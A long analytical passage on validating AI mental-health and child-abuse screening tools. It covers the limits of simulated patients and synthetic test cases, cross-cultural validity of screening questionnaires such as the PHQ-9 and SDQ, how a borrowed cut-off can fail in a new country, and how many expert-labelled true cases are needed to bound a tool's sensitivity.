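*MentalHospital* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) built simulated patients from 1,193 real psychiatric records with identifying details removed. In a survey, 22 clinicians rated the system's clinical fidelity at 3.88 out of 5. Human experts who worked through the simulated consultations reached the recorded diagnosis in 83% of cases, so the simulated patients evidently conveyed much of what was in the records. Although the correct answers came from real clinical judgements rather than a tester's instructions, a language model still generated each patient's replies.

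### A believable conversation can still mislead

Much of the evidence for these newer simulators consists of ratings. A clinician who rates a conversation as realistic thinks a patient could have talked like that. Such ratings do not establish that a test has predictive validity, meaning that a tool's results with simulated patients predict its results with real ones.

A test can overstate a tool's sensitivity even if every simulated conversation is believable. Suppose that half of suicidal users tell a chatbot so openly and half only hint at it, and that a tool detects 95% of the first group and 30% of the second. Its real sensitivity is 62.5%. If 90% of the simulated users speak openly, its measured sensitivity will be 88.5%. A clinician reading the simulated conversations one at a time would have no reason to object, because the error is in the proportion of users who speak openly. An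 expert could check that proportion only by auditing a sample of real conversations.

A simulation can also be useful when it is easy to tell from the real thing. A crash-test dummy is easy to tell from a living driver, but it is useful because engineers have compared its readings with data on real injuries.

People can also miss differences that a systematic comparison picks up. In Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Muttreja and Huang (2026), *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?*, participants identified virtual patients' replies less accurately than chance. Yet in an analysis of more than 2,000 conversation turns, the human replies varied more in emotion. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) also found that simulated patients reproduced the clinical content of conversations well but differed in style and emotional expression. The humans in that comparison were also playing patients.

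Clinicians may not be the best judges either. Belli and colleagues point out that there is no agreed standard of realism for conversations with chatbots. Clinicians know how people talk in therapy, but people are usually much more direct with a chatbot. The project's early *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) describes simulated users as too direct and forthcoming, but reports that clinicians generally found them highly realistic. In the later study by Bentley and colleagues, clinicians rated the simulated users' way of communicating only 2.89 out of 5 on average.

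To measure predictive validity, researchers have to run the same tool with simulated and real users and compare the results. The *Nature Medicine* and customer-service studies did this, but their human users were playing a role. Li and colleagues say their own ratings don't show that SimAI's psychological maps match what drives real patients, and that any safety result from SimAI depends on how valid the simulator is.

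### People who hide what happened, or can't describe it

None of these studies compared simulated patients with people known to be hiding abuse or suicidal thoughts. Any conclusion about such people is therefore inferred from how simulated patients differ from people who were more willing to talk.

Tests with simulated patients are most likely to err by making a screening tool look too sensitive. Simulated patients tend to volunteer information, and instructing them to hold back had little reliable effect in the VERA-MH study. In the depression study, they also used words associated with depression in a larger share of their messages than people did, though less densely within each message. A tool given only a few messages would therefore be more likely to find a sign of depression in a simulated conversation than in a real one.

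People who minimise what happened may be especially hard to imitate. In the surveys by Pereira and colleagues, some children had told nobody because they didn't see the violence as a problem. A language model playing such a child has to write as someone who wouldn't call it abuse, even though its prompt includes the fact that she is abused. It may add hints that a real child would have no reason to give.

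A tool may also miss people who can't describe their health in medical terms. *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI* (Shawon, Irbaz and colleagues, 2026) used simulated patients with different levels of health literacy to test software that helps patients choose an antidepressant. A patient with limited health literacy might mention "my morning pill" for nerves, while a proficient one would name the drug and dose. The software's first choice of medical term was correct 81.9% of the time for the most proficient patients, but only 47.6% for those with limited literacy.

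The gap could be wider with real patients. Each simulated patient worked from a list of medical facts and put them into simpler words, and 95% of those facts came up at least once. But a real child who has no word for what an adult did to her may not mention it at all.

The error could also go the other way, because some simulated cases may be harder to detect than the tester intended. When clinicians disagreed with the VERA-MH instructions about disclosure, they saw more openness than intended about as often as they saw less. They also usually saw less suicide risk than intended. A developer could make a test harder by adding many guarded personas. That would be a reasonable way to look for faults, but the measured sensitivity would depend on how many the developer added.

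ShishuRaksha AI would have the same problem if it used a language model instead of templates to generate its Bengali accounts. The accounts might read much more like a child's writing, but Koli and Jely would still have to guess how many children disclose only in part.

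## What can synthetic tests establish on their own?

A developer can learn from a tool's failure on an invented case without knowing how common such cases are. If a suicide screen misses a message that a suicidal person could well have written, the screen has a fault, however few users write that way. Passing is weaker evidence because it rules out only the faults that the test could have exposed.

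### One failure and many passes

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi et al., 2026) found such a fault in a consumer health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The researchers wrote a case about a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills, and ran it 16 times, varying details such as the patient's race and sex. A banner offering crisis help appeared every time. When they added normal laboratory results and ran the case another 16 times, the banner never appeared. We can recognise this as a fault without data on real users, because normal laboratory results don't make a suicidal person safer.

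The failure rates in the same study are much harder to interpret. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%), the tool advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. But these emergencies came from only two scenarios, an asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In an extra test with four textbook emergencies, such as stroke, the tool made no such error in 128 responses. Pooling the two sets gives a rate of 17%, and a different choice of scenarios would have given a different rate. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of 14,256 simulated mental health conversations, sets fixed probabilities for how simulated users in crisis behave, such as disengaging from the conversation, and similarly warns that these are not estimates of how often real people do so.

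*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how strongly a clean result counts as evidence. Suppose a tool fails on either 1% or 0.5% of cases. If it passes 520 cases in a row, the odds shift towards the lower rate by a factor of about 14. If the two possible rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, the factor is only 1.3. Passing can therefore be good evidence against common faults, but it is weak evidence against rare ones.

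This calculation assumes that the cases are independent and represent the situations the tool will meet. Koli and Jely's 500 children all came from one set of rules, so a test with no failures would put an upper limit on the failure rate only for that generator's output.

Making synthetic test cases harder helps more than adding more of them. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) recommends treating a safety claim as a conjecture that must survive severe tests. To test ShishuRaksha AI, a child psychiatrist could write 20 accounts in which an abused child sounds cheerful or bored. These would probably reveal more faults than 500 accounts generated from templates.

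### Someone has to judge the case

A failure on a synthetic test counts only if the case could occur in practice and the tool's response is wrong. Someone who knows patients has to judge both.

*RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) shows why synthetic images need to be checked against their intended labels. The software adds a disease to a real chest X-ray so that researchers can see how a diagnostic model reacts. All four models tested raised their estimates for diseases the researchers hadn't asked the software to add, which suggests that the models rely on misleading shortcuts. But a radiologist and a radiology trainee inspected 800 edited images between them and found that, although 93% looked realistic, the software had also added an enlarged heart in at least a third of the images for each of the other conditions. A model that reported an enlarged heart in one of those images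 would have been right, but would have been marked wrong if the editing instructions were used as the answer key.

Automatic checks can catch some implausible cases. *Beyond Fidelity* (Kahaki, Webber and colleagues, 2026) describes a toolkit from FDA staff. One of its checks counts synthetic images that break known anatomical rules, because an image can look realistic and still contain an impossible structure. Nobody has comparable rules for what an abused child could write. Most of the toolkit's measures also need real images for comparison, and the FDA staff say it doesn't replace expert judgement.

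An expert reviewing such accounts has one advantage, which is that she only has to judge whether a child could write them, not how many children do. Even a country with only six child psychiatrists could get a useful set of test cases this way.

### The case for synthetic testing

Developers need invented cases because existing test sets contain so few crises. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2026) classified 18,707 consumer health queries from six public benchmarks and found that only 73 (0.39%) involved suicidal thoughts. Sixty-two were forum posts, and just nine came from the benchmarks built on conversations or data from wearable devices. A chatbot could mishandle all 73 and lose less than half a percentage point of its overall score.

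*AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (BN, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case for filling this gap with synthetic data. Real therapy transcripts are scarce and protected by privacy rules, and it would be unethical to expose people in distress to a possibly unsafe system just to measure it. Synthetic conversations avoid both problems and let testers choose the type of trauma and the severity. The paper compares them to cell cultures, which are a poor copy of the human body but let researchers reject harmful drugs before anyone takes them. It counts the differences between synthetic and real conversations as an advantage, a "controlled divergence" that helps locate a system's faults. It treats synthetic tests as a step before clinical trials and doesn't argue that passing them is enough.

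The ethical argument against live experiments is convincing, but it doesn't rule out all use of real data. The same research group had already collected 200 real therapy sessions with the participants' consent. *How Real Are Synthetic Therapy Conversations?* (BN, Mattioli and colleagues, 2025) compared these with 200 synthetic ones.

That comparison also weakens the argument about controlled divergence. Speakers averaged 68.7 words per turn in the real sessions and 22.9 in the synthetic ones, and the synthetic therapists often failed to monitor the patient's distress properly. The researchers attributed the short turns mainly to the limits of the language model, and could measure the difference in length only because they had real sessions. Uncontrolled differences like these don't help locate a fault. Ramaswamy and colleagues controlled the difference by adding the laboratory results and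 keeping the rest of the case the same.

Another concern is that a language model is writing the test for other language models. BN and colleagues reply that the right answers come from clinical manuals, not from the model that wrote the cases. That is a fair answer when the question is whether a therapist followed a treatment protocol, but it doesn't work for a tool that screens for child abuse, because no manual records whether a particular child has been abused.

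In one set of experiments, the only convincing results were single responses bad enough to show a fault. Researchers gave four language models 250 moments from synthetic sessions of prolonged exposure, a treatment in which trauma patients recount a memory in detail and learn to tolerate the distress. The models often interrupted the exercise to calm the patient. One told a client who was recalling a past hostage situation to follow the instructions of the authorities on the scene.

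The scores are less reliable. At the highest risk level, three of the four models averaged 0.22 to 0.33 out of 1 for therapeutic appropriateness, but there were only six scenarios at that level. Three other language models did all the judging, and the average appropriateness score they gave ranged from 0.52 for the strictest to 0.90 for the most lenient. The paper also gives two different scores for Sonnet 4.6 at the highest risk level, 0.72 and 0.33.

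A second experiment used 146 exercises in challenging unhelpful thoughts, plus 29 versions with added signs of distress, such as thoughts of self-harm. According to the paper, the models ranked in the same order in both experiments, but its own figures contradict this. Two models whose scores had collapsed in the first experiment were almost unaffected by the added distress, while Sonnet, the best in the first, fell from 0.96 to 0.84 overall. Sonnet lost points largely because it checked on the client's safety, which the scoring treated as interference. Many therapists would consider it good practice to ask a client about thoughts of self-harm, so the test may be at fault.

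### A crisis filter and a diary app

In *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025) tested a filter from the health company Verily that screens messages for mental health crises. They used language models to write 1,800 messages, half about crises such as suicide, abuse and psychosis, and half about everyday health matters such as appointments and bills. Two clinicians labelled every message and agreed almost perfectly. The filter's sensitivity was 99.0% and its specificity was 99.2%.

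Those figures come from an easy test. In 91% of the crisis messages the writer stated the danger outright, so a filter that caught all of these and missed every ambiguous message would still have had a sensitivity of 91%. The non-crisis topics include no category for people who are upset but safe.

The researchers also ran the filter on 794 messages from an NVIDIA dataset, after two clinicians had reviewed the labels. Sensitivity was almost the same, at 98.2%, but specificity fell to 85.9%. If 2% of messages came from people in crisis, PPV would be 72% using the figures from the first test, but only 12% using those from the second. Even the second test may not show how the filter would perform with real people, because the paper describes the NVIDIA messages as human data in one place but says elsewhere that all the messages in the study were simulated.

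Kim (2026) made better use of invented cases in *SLIP & ETHICS*, a study of a Korean diary app that offers support when an entry suggests the writer is at risk. Over ten weeks, the app analysed 68 entries from ten real users. None triggered its strongest response, so live use showed little about how it would handle a crisis. Kim therefore tested the app on 91 invented entries by five personas.

For the persona in crisis, keyword rules caught 40% of the suicidal content, while warning tags assigned by a language model caught 100%. But this persona wrote only ten entries, and even ten successes out of ten could occur with a true detection rate of about 70% on similar entries.

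The failures are more useful. A persona with a history of trauma wrote "I wish tomorrow morning wouldn't come", and every layer of the app missed it. Another persona had stopped taking medication and went through eight days of very little sleep, impulsive spending and grand plans. The app took no action on any of those days, and on one it labelled the persona's mood a "flow state".

Kim then added tags for these warning signs and tried three language models. The best one caught six of the eight days and raised no false alarms on ten entries by a persona who was happily absorbed in creative work. This is a sensible way to improve a tool, but once a developer has changed a tool to catch particular cases, its results on those cases no longer show whether it would catch similar ones.

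A cheerful entry in the real diaries also set off a child abuse alert, because it contained a Korean phrase meaning "according to one's philosophy" that happens to include the letters of the word for "abuse". A later check cancelled the alert. A synthetic test would include a case like this only if a tester had thought of it.

### Looking for groups the tool serves badly

A real test set may include too few members of a small group to show that a tool works poorly for them. In *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections*, Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026) generated chest X-rays for chosen combinations of age, sex and race, then used these images to estimate how well one diagnostic model worked for each combination. They checked the estimates against a larger set of real X-rays that were not used to train the generator.

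| Groups | Average error in AUC, synthetic X-rays | Average error in AUC, small real test set |
|---|---|---|
| Nine rarest | 0.023 | 0.074 |
| Nine most common | 0.038 | 0.010 |

The synthetic images did better than the real ones for the rarest groups, which had only 6 to 47 images each in the small real test set, but worse for common groups. *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues, 2026), a similar study of chest CT scans, found that synthetic scans ranked seven groups in the same order as a large real set did. However, many of the real scans in that set had also been used to train the generator, which makes the agreement less impressive.

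Both generators learned from large collections of labelled real images, so they could use patterns from common groups to generate images of rare ones. Koli and Jely had no real cases to work from.

Developers without real data can still change one detail of a case, such as the child's sex, and see whether the score changes. A change for no good reason is a fault, but an unchanged score is weaker evidence that there isn't one. Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant effect of race on how often ChatGPT Health underestimated urgency, but their data were compatible with a rate for Black patients anywhere from 8 percentage points lower to 14 higher than for white patients. In abuse screening, even identical scores wouldn't show that a tool works equally well for boys and girls, because real boys and girls may describe abuse in different words.

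### Which claims can synthetic evidence support?

Analytic testing is the clearest use for synthetic data. For example, *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) added two known artefacts to medical images and confirmed that its method for finding weak subgroups identified every combination of the two.

Synthetic tests are less conclusive about missing data. A tester can delete questionnaire answers at random and see whether the score jumps, but real children may skip the questions about what happened to them. Testers can imitate that too, but they have to guess which questions children will skip and how often.

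| Claim about a tool | Is synthetic evidence enough? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| It runs as specified | Yes | The tester knows the correct output |
| It fails on a named case | Yes, if a competent person finds the case plausible and the response wrong | One reproducible failure shows the fault, however rare the case |
| It is robust to missing data | Partly | The result covers only the patterns of missing data that the tester tried |
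| It has a given sensitivity | No | The figure depends on the mix of cases, which the tester chose |
| It is fair across groups | No | Changing one detail can expose unfair treatment, but real groups may differ in ways the cases don't |
| It helps people | No | Nobody in the test receives care, so there are no outcomes to compare |

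## Why do screening tools fail when they move between cultures and languages?

Developers often translate a questionnaire from a rich country and keep its scoring. The tool can then fail because the words don't translate, because people express distress in terms it doesn't ask about, or because the same score reflects a different level of distress. The response to a flag may also be riskier in the new place. A test on synthetic cases will reveal such a problem only if whoever wrote the cases already knew to include it.

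### Questions that lose their meaning

The best evidence comes from the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression questionnaire developed in the United States. Each answer scores 0 to 3, and a total of 10 or more usually counts as a positive screen.

Kohrt, Luitel and colleagues (2016), in *Detection of depression in low resource settings*, adapted the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire for rural Nepal. Nepali has no single word for depression, and literal translations of "feeling down" made no sense to local people. The researchers asked instead about frustration, despair and feeling unable to do anything. When asked whether a problem had occurred on "more than half the days", people tried to recall each day of the past two weeks, so the researchers switched to simpler answer options illustrated with glasses of water.

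Cumbe, Muanido and colleagues had to rewrite a question about concentrating on a newspaper or television for patients in Mozambique (*Validity and item response theory properties of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9*, 2020), because many patients couldn't read well and many poorer households had no television. The new version mentions work, study and household chores.

A question can also be clear but unacceptable to some people. High-caste men in Nepal told Kohrt and colleagues not to ask about suicide because, they said, only mad people thought about it. Women and lower-status men, meeting separately, said the question was important. It distinguished depressed patients from others better than any other question. If the researchers had consulted only the most powerful men, they might have dropped it.

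A translation that suits most people in a country may not suit everyone. *Between leaves and lives*, a study of 451 mothers on Bangladeshi tea plantations, used a Bangla version of the SDQ without separately testing how these families understood the questions. Interviewers simplified the wording when necessary, which probably helped the mothers but also means they didn't all answer the same questions.

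### Distress in other words

Even a perfect translation covers only the symptoms in the original screening tool. Anthropologists use the term "idioms of distress" for the ways a cultural group talks about suffering. In Nepal, people distinguish problems of the heart-mind, the seat of emotion and memory, from problems of the brain-mind, which governs reason and social behaviour. They consider heart-mind problems ordinary but attach a heavy stigma to brain-mind problems.

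Kohrt and colleagues asked 125 primary care patients about both. Trained counsellors then interviewed the patients and found that 17 were depressed. Sixteen of the 17 reported heart-mind problems, but so did 79 of the 108 patients who weren't depressed. A local idiom can therefore be useful as an opening question even if it is a poor test by itself. The researchers suggested asking about heart-mind problems, then whether these interfered with daily life, and giving the full PHQ-9 only to patients who said yes to both. This would halve the number of full questionnaires and still catch 15 of the 17.

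Distress may also appear as a physical complaint, such as headaches or tingling, and some physical symptoms on the questionnaire may have little to do with distress. The appetite question was among the weakest in both Nepal and Mozambique. *Cross-cultural validation of two scales to assess mental wellbeing*, which studied people affected by leprosy in Nepal, found the same and suggests that people who already have little to eat can't easily eat less. Kohrt and colleagues point to stomach infections and parasites as an explanation.

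Software that reads free text has the same problem, even within one language. *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* (Rai, Stade and colleagues, 2024) examined Facebook posts by 868 Black and white Americans. Earlier research had treated frequent use of "I" as a general sign of depression, but in this study its use increased with depression severity only among white participants. Models that predicted depression from posts also did poorly for Black participants, even when trained only on Black participants' posts, so more training data of the same kind may not solve the problem. The study measured depression with a self-report questionnaire, which could account for part of the difference.

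The Korean diary app described earlier missed a wish that morning wouldn't come. A child's account of abuse is likely to be at least as indirect, and a Bengali-speaking child may use many phrases that no keyword list includes.

### When the same score means something else

Measurement invariance is the property that people with the same underlying condition get the same expected score whatever their group or language. If X is the score, θ the person's true level of distress and G the group, then

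E(X | θ, G) = E(X | θ)

When this fails for a single question, psychologists call it differential item functioning. Suppose two people are equally depressed, but only one has plenty of food. If this tends to make them answer the appetite question differently, the question has differential item functioning.

Researchers usually test for invariance with factor analysis. In its simplest form, this treats the answer to each question as

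answer = ν + λθ + error

Here λ is how steeply the answer rises with distress, and ν is the expected answer at the reference level, θ = 0. For questions with only a few possible answers, a set of thresholds replaces ν. There are three levels of invariance, each stricter than the one before:

- **Configural:** the same questions group together in every country.
- **Metric:** each question also has the same λ everywhere.
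- **Scalar:** each question also has the same ν, or the same thresholds, everywhere. Researchers can then compare average scores between countries.

The SDQ, one of the two questionnaires in ShishuRaksha AI, has often failed these tests when adolescents fill it in themselves. *Does the Strengths and Difficulties Questionnaire* (Stevanovic, Urbán and colleagues, 2014) analysed answers from 2,367 adolescents in seven countries, including India, Indonesia and Nigeria. The standard grouping of the questions fitted badly in all seven. No other grouping fitted everywhere, so the study couldn't test the stricter levels.

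*Revising the self-report strengths and difficulties questionnaire for cross-country comparisons* (Duinhof, Lek and colleagues, 2019) analysed 33,233 answers from seven European countries. The statistical model fitted well only after the researchers removed the five questions worded in the opposite direction from the rest. Answers about being "obedient", for example, were almost unrelated to answers about conduct problems. Even then, six factor loadings (λ), which measure how strongly a question is related to the trait it is meant to measure, differed in particular countries, including the loading for fighting in Greece and Slovenia. *Cross-Cultural Comparison of the Strengths and Difficulties Self-Report Questionnaire* (Sourander, Westerlund and colleagues, 2024) studied 26,306 adolescents in 12 Asian and European countries and found a grouping of questions that fitted every country, again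 without the reversed questions. The loadings were equivalent between boys and girls (metric invariance), but not between countries.

Some of the evidence is less negative. *Harmonization of SDQ and ASEBA Phenotypes* reports that, in earlier studies, the SDQ worked similarly across similar cultures and languages but less similarly across distant ones. *Cross-cultural validity of the Pediatric Symptom Checklist* tested another youth questionnaire in five Global South countries and found one strong general distress factor in all of them.

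A questionnaire that fails an invariance test can still be useful within a single country. A school in Dhaka can use its scores even if they aren't comparable with those in Athens, as long as someone has worked out what the scores mean in Dhaka. The danger is in borrowing a cut-off or an average score from elsewhere.

### A cut-off that travels badly

Suppose that in the country where a questionnaire was developed, traumatised children score 20 on average and other children score 10. Scores in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5. The cut-off is 15, one standard deviation from each average, so sensitivity and specificity are both 84%.

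In a second country, children are just as distressed but more reluctant to choose the strongest answer, so they all score 4 points lower. Traumatised children there average 16, only a fifth of a standard deviation above the cut-off, so sensitivity falls to 58%.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original country, cut-off 15 | 84% | 84% | 0.92 |
| Everyone scores 4 points lower, cut-off 15 | 58% | 96% | 0.92 |
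| Everyone scores 4 points lower, cut-off 11 | 84% | 84% | 0.92 |
| Only traumatised children score 4 points lower, cut-off 15 | 58% | 84% | 0.80 |

The AUC doesn't change when everyone scores lower, so a developer who reports only the AUC would miss this problem completely.

The people using the tool might miss it too. In a school of 1,000 children, 20 of them traumatised, the old cut-off would flag about 17 traumatised children and 155 others in the original country. In the second country, it would flag about 12 traumatised children and 35 others. The share of flagged children who are traumatised (the PPV) rises from 10% to 25%, so the tool would seem to be working better to a counsellor who sees only the flagged children.

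Lowering the cut-off to 11 solves the problem when everyone's scores shift equally, but not when only traumatised children score lower, perhaps out of shame or fear. Their scores then overlap more with those of other children, and the best balance is about 73% for both sensitivity and specificity, at a cut-off of 13.

Something similar happens with the PHQ-9. *Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool* cites a large pooled analysis in which sensitivity and specificity were both 85% at the usual cut-off of 10. The table compares these figures with results from Mozambique and Nepal, and with those for older people in *PHQ-9 and PHQ-2 for Screening Depression in Chinese Rural Elderly*.

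| | Sensitivity at 10 | Specificity at 10 | Cut-off with the highest sum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled analysis | 85% | 85% | 10 |
| Mozambique | 35% | 96% | 6 |
| Nepal | 94% | 80% | 12 |
| Rural China, older people | 83% | 95% | 8 |

In Mozambique, the questionnaire's usual cut-off identified only 15 of the 43 depressed people among 502 patients. Lowering it to 6 would have caught 31 but raised the number of false alarms from about 20 to about 98. Cumbe and colleagues judged that too many for a health system with few specialists and recommended a cut-off between 8 and 11, although at 9 the questionnaire still missed more than half the cases.

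These samples are small, so the true sensitivity at a cut-off of 10 could be from about 22% to 50% in Mozambique and from 73% to 99% in Nepal. But the ranges don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The studies also used different diagnostic interviews and different kinds of patients, so culture may not account for all of it. Whatever the cause, a developer couldn't have predicted from the pooled analysis that sensitivity would be far lower in one country and somewhat higher in the other.

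Reviews of many more studies find the same inconsistency. Ali, Ryan and De Silva (2016), in *Validated Screening Tools for Common Mental Disorders*, gathered 273 validations from 153 studies in low- and middle-income countries and found that the accuracy of every tool tested in several settings varied between them. Only 17 of the studies covered children or adolescents, and only one came from Bangladesh. Niyibizi, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic test accuracy*, reviewed tools that could be used with adolescents in sub-Saharan Africa. Results varied between studies for all four questionnaires they pooled, including the PHQ-9, and only 21 of the region's 48 countries had validated any screening tool.

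### What the Bangla questionnaire can support

Bangladesh is better off than many countries because researchers there have tested the SDQ on local children. *Questionnaire screening for mental health problems in Bangladeshi children* (Mullick and Goodman, 2001) studied 261 children aged 4 to 16, 99 from a psychiatric clinic and 162 from the community. Parents and teachers completed the questionnaire, and the older children also answered for themselves. The scores distinguished well between clinic and community children, and also between clinic children with different diagnoses. Clinicians had made those diagnoses without seeing the scores.

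Goodman, Renfrew and Mullick (2000), in *Predicting type of psychiatric disorder from Strengths and Difficulties Questionnaire (SDQ) scores*, used a simple algorithm to predict the disorders of children at clinics in London and Dhaka. The algorithm rated a diagnosis as "probable" for 81% to 91% of the children who definitely had it, and it produced more false alarms than misses.

This is evidence that the questionnaire picks up psychiatric problems in Bangladeshi children, but it is weaker evidence about screening in schools, because the families of children in a clinic sample had already noticed a problem and sought help. The comparison therefore probably has the spectrum bias described earlier. Mullick and Goodman called their study preliminary and asked for tests on a broader range of children, using both international and culture-specific assessments. Neither study tested whether the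 SDQ can detect abuse.

*Cross-national differences in questionnaires do not necessarily reflect comparable differences* (Goodman, Heiervang and colleagues, 2012) compared SDQ results with detailed diagnostic interviews for 29,225 children in seven countries, including Bangladesh. According to the interviews, the share of children with a disorder ranged from 2.2% in India to 17.1% in Russia. Nine ways of counting likely cases from SDQ answers explained between 8% and 56% of the variation between populations, and some populations with similar rates of disorder had very different SDQ results. The interviews may have their own cultural bias, but their creator made or supervised all the ratings, with local professionals, so the standard was at least fairly consistent.

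Koli and Jely cite a Bangla validation of the SDQ but none of ShishuRaksha AI's other questionnaire, the CPSS, although the CPSS is the one with direct questions about trauma. The review *Culture and mental health in Nepal* reports that researchers have adapted the CPSS in neighbouring Nepal. That adaptation would be a useful starting point but no substitute for a Bangla version.

### When a correct flag does harm

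A tool that measures distress accurately can still be unsafe in a new country because flagged cases are handled differently there. In one place, a call to a helpline may bring a social worker and somewhere safe to stay, while in another, an official may visit the home, question the child in front of the abuser and leave.

The cut-off should depend on this. Let p be the probability that a child is being abused. Suppose that flagging an abused child does an amount of good B, and flagging any other child does an amount of harm C. Flagging does more good than harm on average when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means when

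p > C / (B + C)

If B is nine times C, it makes sense to flag a child whose probability of abuse is above 10%. If weak services reduce B to three times C, the threshold rises to 25%. If the response usually leaves abused children in more danger, B is negative and flagging is not justified at any threshold, however accurate the tool is.

Asking the questions can itself do harm. *Stigma, depression, and quality of life among people with pulmonary tuberculosis*, another study in Nepal, used the PHQ-9 but left out the question about feeling like a failure or having let one's family down. The team thought it could upset participants, and qualified counsellors were rare outside Kathmandu. The decision was reasonable, but in the data from Kohrt and colleagues, a version of that question was one of the three best at identifying depressed patients.

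ShishuRaksha AI uses one set of referral thresholds for the whole of Bangladesh. Its report is in Bangla so that local staff can understand it, but an abusive relative could also understand it if a copy reached the child's home.

### Why synthetic cases hide all this

Koli and Jely drew their questionnaire scores from distributions consistent with published cut-offs. A typical traumatised child in such a dataset scores above the cut-off because the researchers chose a distribution that puts her there. In the worked example, this amounts to testing the tool on children from the original country and labelling them Bangladeshi. The test would show a sensitivity of 84% even if the answers of real Bangladeshi children reduced it to 58%.

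The other channels make similar assumptions. The drawing markers come from the international literature, but a feature in a drawing can be identified as unusual only by comparison with how local children usually draw. The accounts are in Bengali, but they come from templates, so they contain only the expressions the template writer thought of.

A developer could add a cultural shift to the generator, but would have to guess its size and direction. Calculating how large a shift the tool could tolerate would be more useful. In the worked example, sensitivity falls below 70% once traumatised children score only about 2.4 points lower than expected. The calculation can't establish whether such a shift exists.

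Test cases written by a language model would be more varied, but they could omit the same signs of distress that the screening tool misses if it uses the same model or a similar one. Suppose 40% of distressed children use a local expression that the model doesn't associate with distress. The model won't include that expression in the test cases, and it won't recognize it as a sign of distress in a real child's account. If it detects 95% of the children who use familiar language and none of the others, its sensitivity will be 95% in the test and 57% in the school.

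Language models also tend to portray members of a group as too alike. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, compared four models with 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities. They argue that training rewards a model for producing likely answers, so it underrepresents variety within a group. Writers also rarely state their identity online, so a model asked to speak as a member of a group may reproduce what outsiders say about that group. A model asked to write as an abused village girl in Bangladesh could easily make both errors. Newer models may know more Bengali expressions, but a developer would still need real accounts to learn how often children use them.

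Developers hope that synthetic data can stand in for groups missing from medical records. In *Synthetic Data and Health Equity*, which discusses race and health data in the United States, Gallon (2024) warns that this could worsen health inequities if developers ignore why those groups are missing. For abused children in Bangladesh, the reasons include stigma and fear of telling anyone, which also affect what a child will tell a screening tool.

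### How to adapt a tool

The Nepali and Mozambican teams followed broadly similar procedures, although not in exactly the same order:

1. **Translation.** Bilingual people translate each question, aiming for the same meaning and not the same words.
2. **Local expert review.** Mental health professionals who know the population check whether each question describes the condition as it appears there. Questions about loss of interest in sex, for example, reveal little where women can't admit to any.
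3. **Interviews about understanding.** People like the future users explain what they think each question means and suggest better wording. Cumbe and colleagues interviewed 12 patients, while Kohrt and colleagues held four group discussions with 38 people, a third of whom couldn't read.
4. **Back-translation.** Someone who hasn't seen the original translates the new version back, and the team compares the two.
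5. **Pilot.** Staff try out the finished tool under realistic conditions. For *Cross-cultural validation of the Bengali version KIDSCREEN-27 quality of life questionnaire*, interviewers read the questions aloud because many participants had limited literacy.
6. **Comparison with a local reference standard.** Trained interviewers assess people without knowing their scores, and the team calculates sensitivity and specificity and chooses a cut-off.

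Back-translation can miss translation errors. A word-for-word translation of "feeling down" could come back into English as "feeling down" and pass the check, even if the people being screened don't understand it. Interviewing them is a better way to catch this kind of mistake. The check would be even weaker if one language model translated in both directions, because it could make the same mistake each way.

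The reference standard needs adapting too. Cumbe and colleagues started from a Brazilian Portuguese version of their diagnostic interview, adapted it to Mozambique and piloted it with 14 patients. Psychiatrists were scarce, so Kohrt and colleagues used counsellors instead, trained them for a week and checked that their ratings agreed closely.

A developer can complete the first five steps without records of any abused children. Ordinary children, parents and teachers can explain how they understand a question, and local clinicians can point out missing expressions. Tests of measurement invariance require answers from several hundred people in each group, but no diagnoses. Bangladesh has researchers who can do this kind of work. Mozumder, Keya and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of the Bangla PHQ-4 in rural and urban community samples*, tested a four-question anxiety and depression screen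 on 357 adults from one urban and two rural communities. Mental health professionals collected the data.

These early steps can't replace the last one. The Mozambican questionnaire went through careful translation, expert discussion and patient interviews, but the usual cut-off still missed about two-thirds of the depressed patients.

A pilot can at least reveal a possible problem. In the worked example, the cut-off flags 17% of children in the original country but only 5% in the second. A team that saw such a low figure in its pilot would know that something had changed, but not whether the local children were less distressed or just answered differently. To find out, the team would need experts to assess some of the children, including some the tool did not flag.

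## How much can a small number of expert labels prove?

A few hundred expert reviews can show that a screening tool raises too many false alarms, but they can rarely show that it misses few true cases, because a few hundred ordinary people include only a handful of them. Machine labels can reduce the number of expert reviews a team needs, but only if the cases are real rather than synthetic.

### Only true cases count

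Suppose experts review a random group of real people and find n true cases, and the tool flagged every one of them. Its measured sensitivity is 100%, but a worse tool could have had a lucky run. A tool with a true sensitivity of s catches n cases in a row with probability sⁿ. Statisticians conventionally rule out any s that makes this probability less than 5%. The lowest sensitivity they can't rule out, known as the one-sided 95% lower bound, is

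0.05^(1/n)

| True cases, all flagged | Lower bound on sensitivity | Random reviews needed at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 61% | 600 |
| 14 | 81% | 1,400 |
| 29 | 90% | 2,900 |
| 59 | 95% | 5,900 |
| 299 | 99% | 29,900 |

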